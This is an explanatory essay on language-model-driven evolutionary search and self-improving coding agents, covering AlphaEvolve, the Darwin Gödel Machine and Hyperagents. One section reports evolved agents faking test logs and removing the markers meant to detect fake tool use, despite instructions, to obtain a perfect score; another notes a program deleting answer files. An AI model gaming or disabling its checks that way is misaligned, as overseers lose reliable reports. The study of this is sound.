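Ofria's digital organisms could evolve through random changes because they use a programming language in which any sequence of instructions runs. In ordinary programming languages, a random change is much more likely to break the program. In Python, the controller of the wall-avoiding robot could be the line `turn = 3*left - 4*right`. There are 2,162 ways to replace one of its 23 characters with another from the keyboard. Only about 90 of the resulting programs still run, and most of those differ only in a number or an operator. Adding a useful rule at random is much less likely. The chance of typing the 22 characters of `if left > 8: turn = 30` is less than 1 in $10^{43}$.

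Researchers had found ways to mutate programs without breaking their grammar. Koza's genetic programming swaps whole branches of a program, and AutoML-Zero inserts complete instructions from a predefined list. But both methods choose mutations without regard to what the program is for, so nearly all of them are useless.

A language model has been trained on a lot of working code, so its edits usually run and tend to be changes a programmer might try. If its prompt contains the program, its score and its error messages, it can also aim its edits at a particular weakness, as Turing's experimenter could.

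### Walking robots and a card game

Lehman, Gordon and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Evolution through Large Models*. They trained a language model on programmers' code changes and the descriptions that accompanied them. MAP-Elites then used this model to mutate Python programs that built two-dimensional walking robots. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, although the original model's training data included nothing from this robot simulator.

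In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the method to mathematics with *FunSearch*. One of their problems generalizes the card game Set. In the game, each card has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest number of cards that can be chosen without including a set. For the ordinary deck of 81 cards, the answer is 20. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the answer is unknown. The largest known collection without a set had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

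FunSearch evolved only a short function that ranks the cards. A fixed program went through them in that order and kept every card that didn't complete a set. The search needed millions of replies from a small language model, and larger models didn't help.

### One round of AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended this approach from one function of 10 to 20 lines to whole files with hundreds of lines. The user writes a starting program and marks the parts that may change. This program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The user also writes the evaluator, which runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

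1. It draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any instructions or background papers that the user has supplied.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each one quotes a block of the parent's code and gives the new code to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, which gives a child program.
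5. The evaluator tests the child in stages, easy tests first, and stops if the results are poor.
6. The child goes into the database with its scores and outputs.

The database is based partly on MAP-Elites and also keeps separate populations so that one early success doesn't take over. The inspiration programs serve the same purpose as crossover. A language model can read several programs and adapt an idea from one for use in another, whereas it would be hard to cut two programs at matching places and join the halves.

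A single edit can also make several coordinated changes. In an illustration from the paper, the model suggests that an image classifier is too small, replaces its three blocks of layers with six, and switches to a training method that discourages large weights.

The staged tests in step 5 save a lot of computation. If a full test takes ten hours, testing 1,000 candidates takes 10,000 hours. If a one-minute test can first reject 95% of them, the total falls to about 517 hours. The risk is that a quick test can reject a program that would have done well in the full one. The same risk arose with the evolved robot bodies, whose early scores hardly predicted their final ones.

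AlphaEvolve used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. It typically needed thousands of replies, while FunSearch needed millions, and unlike FunSearch, it did better with stronger models.

### Multiplying matrices

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven, by multiplying sums of entries and using the products more than once. Two of his products are

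$$p_1 = a_{11}(b_{12} - b_{22}), \qquad p_2 = (a_{11} + a_{12})\,b_{22}.$$

Their sum is $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$, the top right entry of the answer, and each of them also contributes to another entry. The method needs more additions, but this matters little for large matrices, which can be split into large blocks that take much longer to multiply than to add. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications to multiply two such matrices, instead of 64.

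AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers that needs 48 scalar multiplications. It improved on the best known count for 14 of 54 matrix sizes. For a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 6 one, for example, the count fell from 93 to 90. For two 3 × 3 matrices, it only matched the best known count of 23.

The language model edited a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, rather than writing down the 48 products itself. The evaluator scored each version of the program by the lowest number of products it reached and how often it reached that number from random starting points. Over 15 mutations, the additions to the program included random noise to help it explore and a penalty that pulled the coefficients towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator rounded the coefficients to such numbers before checking the result, so a method that was only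 nearly right would fail.

Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. The setting matters because Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had needed only 47 multiplications, but in an arithmetic with just the numbers 0 and 1. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work when the entries are blocks. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) also notes that an earlier paper had announced a similar result. The gain is modest too, since removing one multiplication in 49 reduces the total by about 2% each time the matrices become four times as wide.

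Dumas and colleagues then improved AlphaEvolve's method by finding a change of coordinates that turns its complex coefficients into ordinary fractions, with the same 48 multiplications. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* still lists 48 as the best known count.

Rival searches do well without a language model. *Flip graph* searches start from a correct method for multiplying matrices and make random changes that keep it correct. Suppose the method adds the product $ab$ to some outputs $c$ and the product $ab'$ to other outputs $c'$. It could instead add $a(b+b')$ to $c$, add $ab'$ to $c'$, and subtract $ab'$ from $c$. The number of products stays the same, but after enough of these changes, two products sometimes merge into one. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports improvements for about thirty matrix sizes, and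 *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) reports them for 207. Random mutation is good enough here because mathematicians have found a kind of mutation that always leaves the method correct.

On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Many of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, and the previous record was 592.

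### Google's figures for its own computers

Google has also applied AlphaEvolve to the hardware and software it uses to build AI. The company reported these results itself, and outsiders can't check most of them.

The first concerns the assignment of jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a short function that ranks the available machines,

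$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

where $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. If a job would use half of both, the score is −3. If it would use half the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, the score is −5.8. The function therefore favors machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. They developed it in a simulator with past workloads, tested it on workloads it had not met, and measured the effect again after deployment, so this figure doesn't depend on the simulator alone.

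The second result concerns a matrix-multiplication *kernel*, a small piece of code that runs very often during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve changed how the kernel divides large matrices into tiles, which made it 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. AlphaEvolve didn't change the kernel's mathematics, so the search couldn't gain speed by computing the wrong answer.

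The work also saved engineers' time, though Google's accounts differ on how much. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), compares days of automated experiments with weeks of expert effort, while the paper by Novikov and colleagues compares them with several months.

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, Google's AI chip. Chip designers confirmed that the change was correct. According to the paper, however, the software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement.

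A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool in the design of the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, mentions a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a task that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The account doesn't give a figure for how much the new circuit improves the chips, and it lists only successes, leaving out the failures and the cost.

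### Open-source versions

Google hasn't released AlphaEvolve's code, but several groups have built similar systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, which Georgiev and colleagues mention. OpenEvolve uses an archive like the one in MAP-Elites. ShinkaEvolve is designed to need fewer candidates. It rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones and learns which language model to use. DeepEvolve adds a search of the scientific literature, as the title of *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) suggests.

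In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) compared their system, CodeEvolve, with two of these. All three used the same open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the same budget. The table gives the average of three runs on three of the nine problems.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | OpenEvolve | CodeEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square, total radius (higher is better) | 2.476 | 2.550 | 2.636 |
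| 12 hexagons in a larger one, side length (lower is better) | 5.075 | 4.020 | 4.108 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, bound (lower is better) | 1.522 | 1.580 | 1.547 |

CodeEvolve had the best average on six of the nine. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of them, sometimes by a tiny margin, such as 2.63598 against 2.63586 for the 26 circles. That comparison is less controlled, because nobody outside Google can rerun AlphaEvolve with the same budget. On the circles, CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's score after about 900 calls to the open model, which cost roughly $6. It needed about 400 calls with Google's Gemini 2.5 models, but those calls cost around $35.

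### Does evolution add anything?

A good language model might find these programs anyway if someone asked it often enough. Evolution should help when a solution takes several steps. Suppose it needs three changes, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of appearing in a reply. Getting all three in the same reply takes 125,000 attempts on average. If the database keeps each change as it appears, in whatever order, the average drops to about 91 attempts. This assumes that every change raises the score by itself. The advantage also disappears if a better model can make all three changes at once.

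Novikov and colleagues tested this by giving the language model the same starting program every time. With equal computation, that method did worse than evolution on both matrix multiplication and the touching spheres. Assumpção and colleagues ran a similar test and added a third version, a plain evolutionary loop without their refinements. On a problem with 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score. With 26 circles, the plain loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system.

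But a model that starts afresh each time, without any feedback, is a weak baseline. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems. In their own test, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs and tuned only the adjustable numbers in the code, such as step sizes and time limits. They used Bayesian optimization, the method also used for the legged metamachines. Each program got 24 evaluations, whereas a complete run had 100 rounds of evolution.

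This tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. Of the 15 tuned programs that were also compared with the best program from the whole run, 13 were at least as good. On one geometry problem, the run had ended with a score of 0.521, but tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. Much of the later evolution on these mathematical problems was therefore an inefficient way to adjust numbers. The tuned programs still got their structure from the earlier rounds, so the test doesn't show that evolution was unnecessary from the start.

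Pelleriti and colleagues had recorded 121 runs with four open-source systems, five language models and 16 tasks, six from mathematics and ten from programming competitions. The records point to a lot of wasted effort:

- In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. This share grew during the run in 118 of the 121 cases. (Restoring a line isn't always a mistake, since it may work better after other code has changed.)
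- The best program was usually only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics, and four in the programming competitions. Most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it.
- Adjusting numbers was the most common kind of edit. Changes to a program's overall design were more likely to raise the score, as were changes that made it more efficient. Importing an outside software library seemed to help most, but the language model that sorted the edits wasn't reliable for this category.

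They also took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and sent the language model the same prompt ten more times for each. It almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original's score. Reaching a new best score therefore depends partly on luck and partly on what earlier rounds had put into the prompt.

In the programming competitions, the systems selected programs by their scores on public tests, and the researchers later scored the best ones on private tests. For two of the four systems, the private score got worse as the public score improved on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, the changes that OpenEvolve selected gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while those that ShinkaEvolve selected lost 1,610.

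These runs were short compared with AlphaEvolve's, which can involve thousands of replies, so longer searches may behave differently. Still, a high final score alone doesn't show that a system has invented a new algorithm, because it could have tuned an old one or fitted the public tests.

### The evaluator has to be good

The search for bijections shows how a weak evaluator can limit results. A *bijection* is a rule that pairs the members of two sets one to one, with none left over. Mathematicians look for bijections because a good one explains why two sets have the same size. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* describes a 2025 attempt to find some with OpenEvolve, using three problems about staircase-like paths, two with known answers and one open. The system showed some promise but did not find a new bijection of research quality.

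A computer can easily check whether a rule pairs up two finite sets, but a rule can pass this check without explaining anything. For example, a program can list both sets and match the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on. A rule that works for most small examples may also be very different from one that works for all of them, so the score gives the search little guidance. Part of the score also came from the language model with the erratic ratings described in the previous section.

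The matrix problem is much better suited to this kind of search. A computer can check a proposed method exactly with simple algebra, and fewer multiplications are better by definition. The checks on the kernel were similarly clear, because it had to run faster on real chips without changing its mathematics.

The evaluator also has to run automatically and use little enough computing time to test many candidates. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand. They consider about 100 computer-hours per candidate practical, but testing a thousand candidates at that rate would take a single machine more than 11 years, so the tests have to run in parallel on a large cluster.

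Writing a good evaluator can take a long time. Bäuerle and colleagues found that the experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months on this kind of work. Many constraints became apparent only when the search produced a solution that broke them.

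## Can a system improve the process that improves it?

AlphaEvolve improves the programs that users give it, but the code that runs the search stays as its engineers wrote it. A system that could also rewrite this code might become better at finding further improvements. It would need some way to tell a good rewrite from a bad one. An early proposal required a mathematical proof, while systems built since 2024 mostly rely on tests.

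### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. The designer also supplies a utility function, such as the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time $t$ to the end of its life $T$:

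$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The proof searcher works from axioms. These describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, the designer's assumptions about the environment, the utility function and the machine's own initial code. From them it tries to prove, for some new program, that

$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the current program}).$$

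Once it has such a proof, the machine runs the new program, which can overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Keeping the current program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose a rewrite would add 5 units of reward but delete the proof searcher, while continued searching would add 8 on average. The inequality is then false, so it can't be proved from sound axioms, and the machine keeps searching. For this reason Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal, though only relative to its axioms and its utility function. The same comparison covers improvements to the improver. If a rewrite speeds up the proof searcher, its utility includes the benefit of all the later rewrites the faster searcher will find.

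The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, not calculate either one. That can be easy, such as when a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to carry out. But Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some rewrites that would help.

Time is a more practical obstacle. The initial searcher runs many small proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks with its length. With $K$ possible instructions, a program of length $l$ gets a share of $K^{-l}$. If there are 50 instructions and the right program has 10 of them, its share is about 1 in $10^{17}$. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search could take around $10^{20}$ steps, or 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher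 has the best possible order of growth, but order of growth leaves out constant factors, including the $10^{17}$ here.

The axioms are a problem too. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a test-running tool to a coding agent. Even this seemingly obvious improvement may suit one set-up and confuse the agent in another, and the effect depends on how the underlying model was trained. Nobody knows how to derive that effect from axioms. According to Yu and colleagues, implementation was not feasible until capable language-model agents arrived. Even then, researchers got a working system by dropping the requirement for a proof.

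### Tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents. Each agent combines a fixed foundation model with a scaffold of Python code, prompts and tools, which serves as the genome. Since editing a scaffold is a coding task, Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that score better on coding tests will also be better at editing themselves.

They used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages. A run starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The program then repeats these steps:

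1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a task it failed, proposes one general improvement, and writes this up as a programming task.
3. The parent carries out the task on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents on SWE-bench get another 140.
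5. Any child that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score $\alpha$, as a fraction of tasks solved, and on the number $n$ of its working children:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

The program sums these weights over the archive, and each agent's probability is its share of the total. Here is an archive with three agents.

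| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 41% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 49% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 10% |

B is the most likely parent because the search has already tried A four times. C could still be chosen, as could any agent without a perfect score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. The best openly available agent designed by people, as of April 2025, solved 51.0% of the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winner had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, so a good part of its apparent gain came from selecting the best of many agents on a small test.

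The improvements are the kind a programmer would make. One agent gained the ability to view a range of lines and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Another change made the agent check its answer and retry up to three times if it had changed nothing or edited only test files. Later versions produced several solutions and had a model choose between them. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

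The model that proposed improvements could read the official tests for the failed task, so an agent might in principle have ended up with the answers built in. Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

### How much did self-improvement contribute?

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers changed one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
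|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, one bad edit made all the later ones harder, and the system made almost no progress. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Maxime Robeyns and colleagues published at about the same time, always branches from the best agent.

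The most informative version is the one in which the starting agent makes all the edits, because it evolves coding agents but never uses a better one to make the next edit. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with the full system's 30, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary evolution with a language model writing the mutations, and self-improvement added the rest. A more direct sign of self-improvement is that 51.3% of the child agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made the edits.

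These comparisons have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. All versions ran for the same number of rounds, but a run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. With twice the budget, these two versions might have closed some of the gap, although their progress had already slowed. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits while o3-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, was used for the tests, so a better test score is only indirect evidence of better editing.

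The researchers also put other models into the starting agent and the best evolved agent, without any further evolution.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
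| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over between models. That is clearly true on SWE-bench, where the newer Claude model gained even more than the model used in the search. But on Polyglot the benefit nearly disappeared with the Claude models, perhaps because the evolved scaffold mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. Some improvement also carried over between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score, and the one evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench.

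### The faked log and the missing markers

A language model can only produce text. To run a program's tests, an agent writes a request in a fixed format, the scaffold carries it out, and the output comes back as text for the model to read. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a public account of the project, describes cases in which the model itself wrote a log that looked as if the tests had run and passed, when they had never run. The model read this log at the next step, so the agent carried on as though its changes had passed.

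Sakana AI calls this hacking the reward function, but the made-up log is probably better described as an error that misled the agent itself. The official tests decide the score on SWE-bench, and a made-up log can't make the code pass them. If anything, the log would lower the agent's score by stopping the agent from looking for bugs.

The researchers then tried to fix the false tool use by making it the target of the search. They added markers to reveal when an agent had only pretended to use a tool, wrote a scoring function that relied on these markers, and had the Darwin Gödel Machine optimize the score. Many of the resulting edits did address the problem. In some cases, though, the agent removed the markers despite explicit instructions not to, a clear case of specification gaming. The scoring function then had nothing to detect and recorded success, and one such agent got a perfect score.

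Evolution had disabled checks before. In one case, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers. But this language model, unlike a random mutation, could be given instructions, and it had been. An instruction in a prompt makes some edits less likely but doesn't rule them out, and selection favors whatever raises the score. The researchers caught the removal because the archive records every edit along each line of descent. Sakana AI describes this instance as easy to detect and says preventing such attempts will take more work.

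### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine prefers parents with high scores, on the assumption that good coders make good self-editors. A group that includes Schmidhuber tested this assumption. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will become. Their system pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a *clade*:

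$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade of } a}{\text{tests taken in the clade of } a}$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Suppose agents P and Q each have two children.

| Agent | Own tests passed | Children's tests passed | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10, 3 of 10 | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Q | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10, 7 of 10 | 17 of 30 (57%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would make P about 2.7 times as likely as Q to be the next parent. By the clade measure, Q is the better choice because its edits have led to better agents and P's to worse ones. For each agent, the program draws a random success rate that is plausible given the clade's results, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. Draws for an agent with few results vary widely, so it occasionally gets chosen.

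The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making agents from testing them. It assigns one test at a time, so it can give the next test to an older, more promising agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead gives every new agent a batch of tests straight away, even if the agent keeps failing them.

In the researchers' experiments, the clade measure had a correlation of 0.78 with long-term improvement on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures that earlier systems used. The best agent scored 56.67% on SWE-bench, while the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA scored 50% and 53.33%, though not necessarily in that order. These percentages would fit 34, 30 and 32 tasks out of 60. If the set was that small, a lead of two tasks could easily be luck, and the higher correlations and the 2.38-fold reduction in computer time are stronger evidence for the method. *Hierarchical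 Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a similarly narrow lead for another recent method, group-evolving agents. The lowest of its top five agents scored 58.3%, compared with 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's best.

Wang and colleagues also prove that if a system had the true clade values, including those of descendants that don't exist yet, it could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that every self-edit uses the same amount of the budget, and that the Gödel machine's proofs use none of it. A real system has to estimate an agent's clade value from the descendants produced so far, or from the agent's own score if it has none yet.

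### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine never evolves the procedure that examines a failure and proposes what to change. People wrote that procedure for coding. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks gets better at editing itself, which isn't true outside coding. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

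*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts both jobs into one editable program, called a *hyperagent*. Its *task agent* does the task, and its *meta agent* edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The initial meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and it can change anything in that code. The archive works as before.

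The researchers chose four domains:

- Coding, with the Polyglot benchmark.
- Paper review, in which the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper.
- Reward design, in which the agent writes a reward function and a simulated four-legged robot trains on it. During the search, the robot has to walk forward. In the final test, the agent has to write a new reward that gets the robot's body as high as possible.
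- Grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the researchers held back for a later test.

The hyperagents' coding score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly what the Darwin Gödel Machine had achieved. The 3 November 2026 version of the paper gives these median test scores for paper review and reward design, on a scale from 0 to 1, over five runs of 100 rounds each.

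| Method | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, initial meta agent makes all the edits | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review are misleading. The initial agent scored 0.0 because its answers weren't in the required format, and the researchers say this doesn't mean the underlying model couldn't review papers. An agent that fixes the format can immediately score around half marks. The version without an archive has a median of 0.0, but its confidence interval reaches 0.560, so at least one of its runs evidently fixed the format. Part of the difference between 0.0 and 0.710 therefore comes from whether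 the formatting problem was solved.

The hand-customized Darwin Gödel Machine is a fairer comparison. Hyperagents had the higher median in both domains, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only five runs per method, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The hyperagents at least appear to have managed without the customization that people had to supply for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

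The robots also behaved differently. A reward for height alone tends to produce a robot that stands as tall as it can, although it could get higher by jumping. Hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the customized system often got no further than rewards that made it stand.

### Does a better improver help with a new task?

A rising task score doesn't show whether the meta agent has improved, since the task agent may account for all of it. The researchers therefore measured the meta agent separately. They froze it, let it produce up to 50 new task agents from a given starting one, and chose the best of these on a validation set. With $S$ as the test score, $A$ as the starting task agent and $A^*$ as the chosen one,

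$$\text{imp@50} = S(A^*) - S(A).$$

Researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and reward design and applied them to mathematics grading, a task new to the agents. They also transferred each component alone to find out which one mattered.

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
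| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of 0.0 on the same test, so the evolved meta agents had acquired something useful for a task they hadn't met. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to general tools that the meta agents had built, such as a record of each generation's scores and a memory of what earlier edits had done. In one memory entry, a meta agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, and that generation 64 was better balanced. After a later edit, the reviewing agent accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent recorded this as an overcorrection and proposed clearer reasons for rejection.

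This is the best evidence so far that such a system can improve its own improver, but formatting affects this result too. The initial grader also scored 0.0 because its output had the wrong format, and the transferred agents started at 0.0 too. A meta agent that spots the format error in its test results gains most of a typical score in one step. The imp@50 of 0.630 includes both this step and any real progress in grading, and the table doesn't report them separately.

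In a longer experiment, the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds. Hyperagents that started with the transferred code reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The transferred meta agent gave a faster start, but the system could develop a comparable one by itself. When the researchers started from an existing human-designed grader and a transferred meta agent, accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

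Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't establish self-accelerating or unbounded improvement. To show acceleration, they would need to measure a series of meta agents and find that each improvement was larger than the one before, or took less time. The transfer test covers only two points in that series, the initial meta agents and the evolved ones. People also fixed the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, how the program chose parents. In preliminary trials, the system could also edit parent selection.

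### Changing the scaffold or the model

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents changed the scaffold around the foundation model but not the model's weights. Other self-editing agents do the same. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which patches its own program while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its tools during a task.

The choice of model can matter more than the scaffold. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds of evolution raised the score with o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. The unchanged starting agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SWE-bench, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting agent, which could edit a file only by rewriting all of it. A good scaffold lets a model use the abilities it has, so the gain from a new scaffold depends on how much the old one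 limited the model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper acknowledges that the foundation model limits what the system can achieve. It suggests that a later version could rewrite its own training script to produce a new foundation model, but leaves this out because of the computation it would take. Testing one edited scaffold on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. A search over training scripts would have to train a model for every candidate before testing it, as architecture search does with much smaller networks. Some systems update a model's weights with data it generated, but every new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments ran on a model that people had trained.

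## Could machines designing their successors set off runaway progress?

The hyperagent experiments didn't show whether improvements would keep coming faster over many generations, as runaway progress requires. The idea that they might is much older than any system that could test it, and goes back to John von Neumann's argument about what machines can build and I. J. Good's argument about what they can design.

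### Von Neumann's constructor

In the late 1940s von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician, asked whether a machine could build another machine more complex than itself. Organisms have offspring as complex as themselves, and over many generations some lineages have become more complex. A machine tool, however, is more complicated than the parts it makes. If machines could only build things simpler than themselves, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last.

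*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* explains that von Neumann's solution was to separate the machine that builds from a description that it can copy and vary. His design has three working parts. The constructor $A$ reads a description and builds what it describes. The copier $B$ duplicates a description without interpreting it. The controller $C$ runs $A$ and then $B$, and puts the copied description into the new machine.

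Write $\phi(X)$ for the description of a machine $X$. If the three parts receive $\phi(A+B+C)$, they build another $A+B+C$ with its own description, so the machine reproduces. If the description also includes some extra device $F$, such as a gripper, the outcome is

$$(A+B+C) + \phi(A+B+C+F) \;\rightarrow\; (A+B+C+F) + \phi(A+B+C+F).$$

The child has a gripper that its parent lacked, and it can pass the gripper on because it also has the description. Since $B$ copies the description as it stands, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

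The description works like a genome, and a random change in it appears in all later generations. The machines described so far lack parts of this design. The cube robots had no constructor of their own and were glued together by a robotic arm, and the C-shaped xenobots had no heritable description of their shape.

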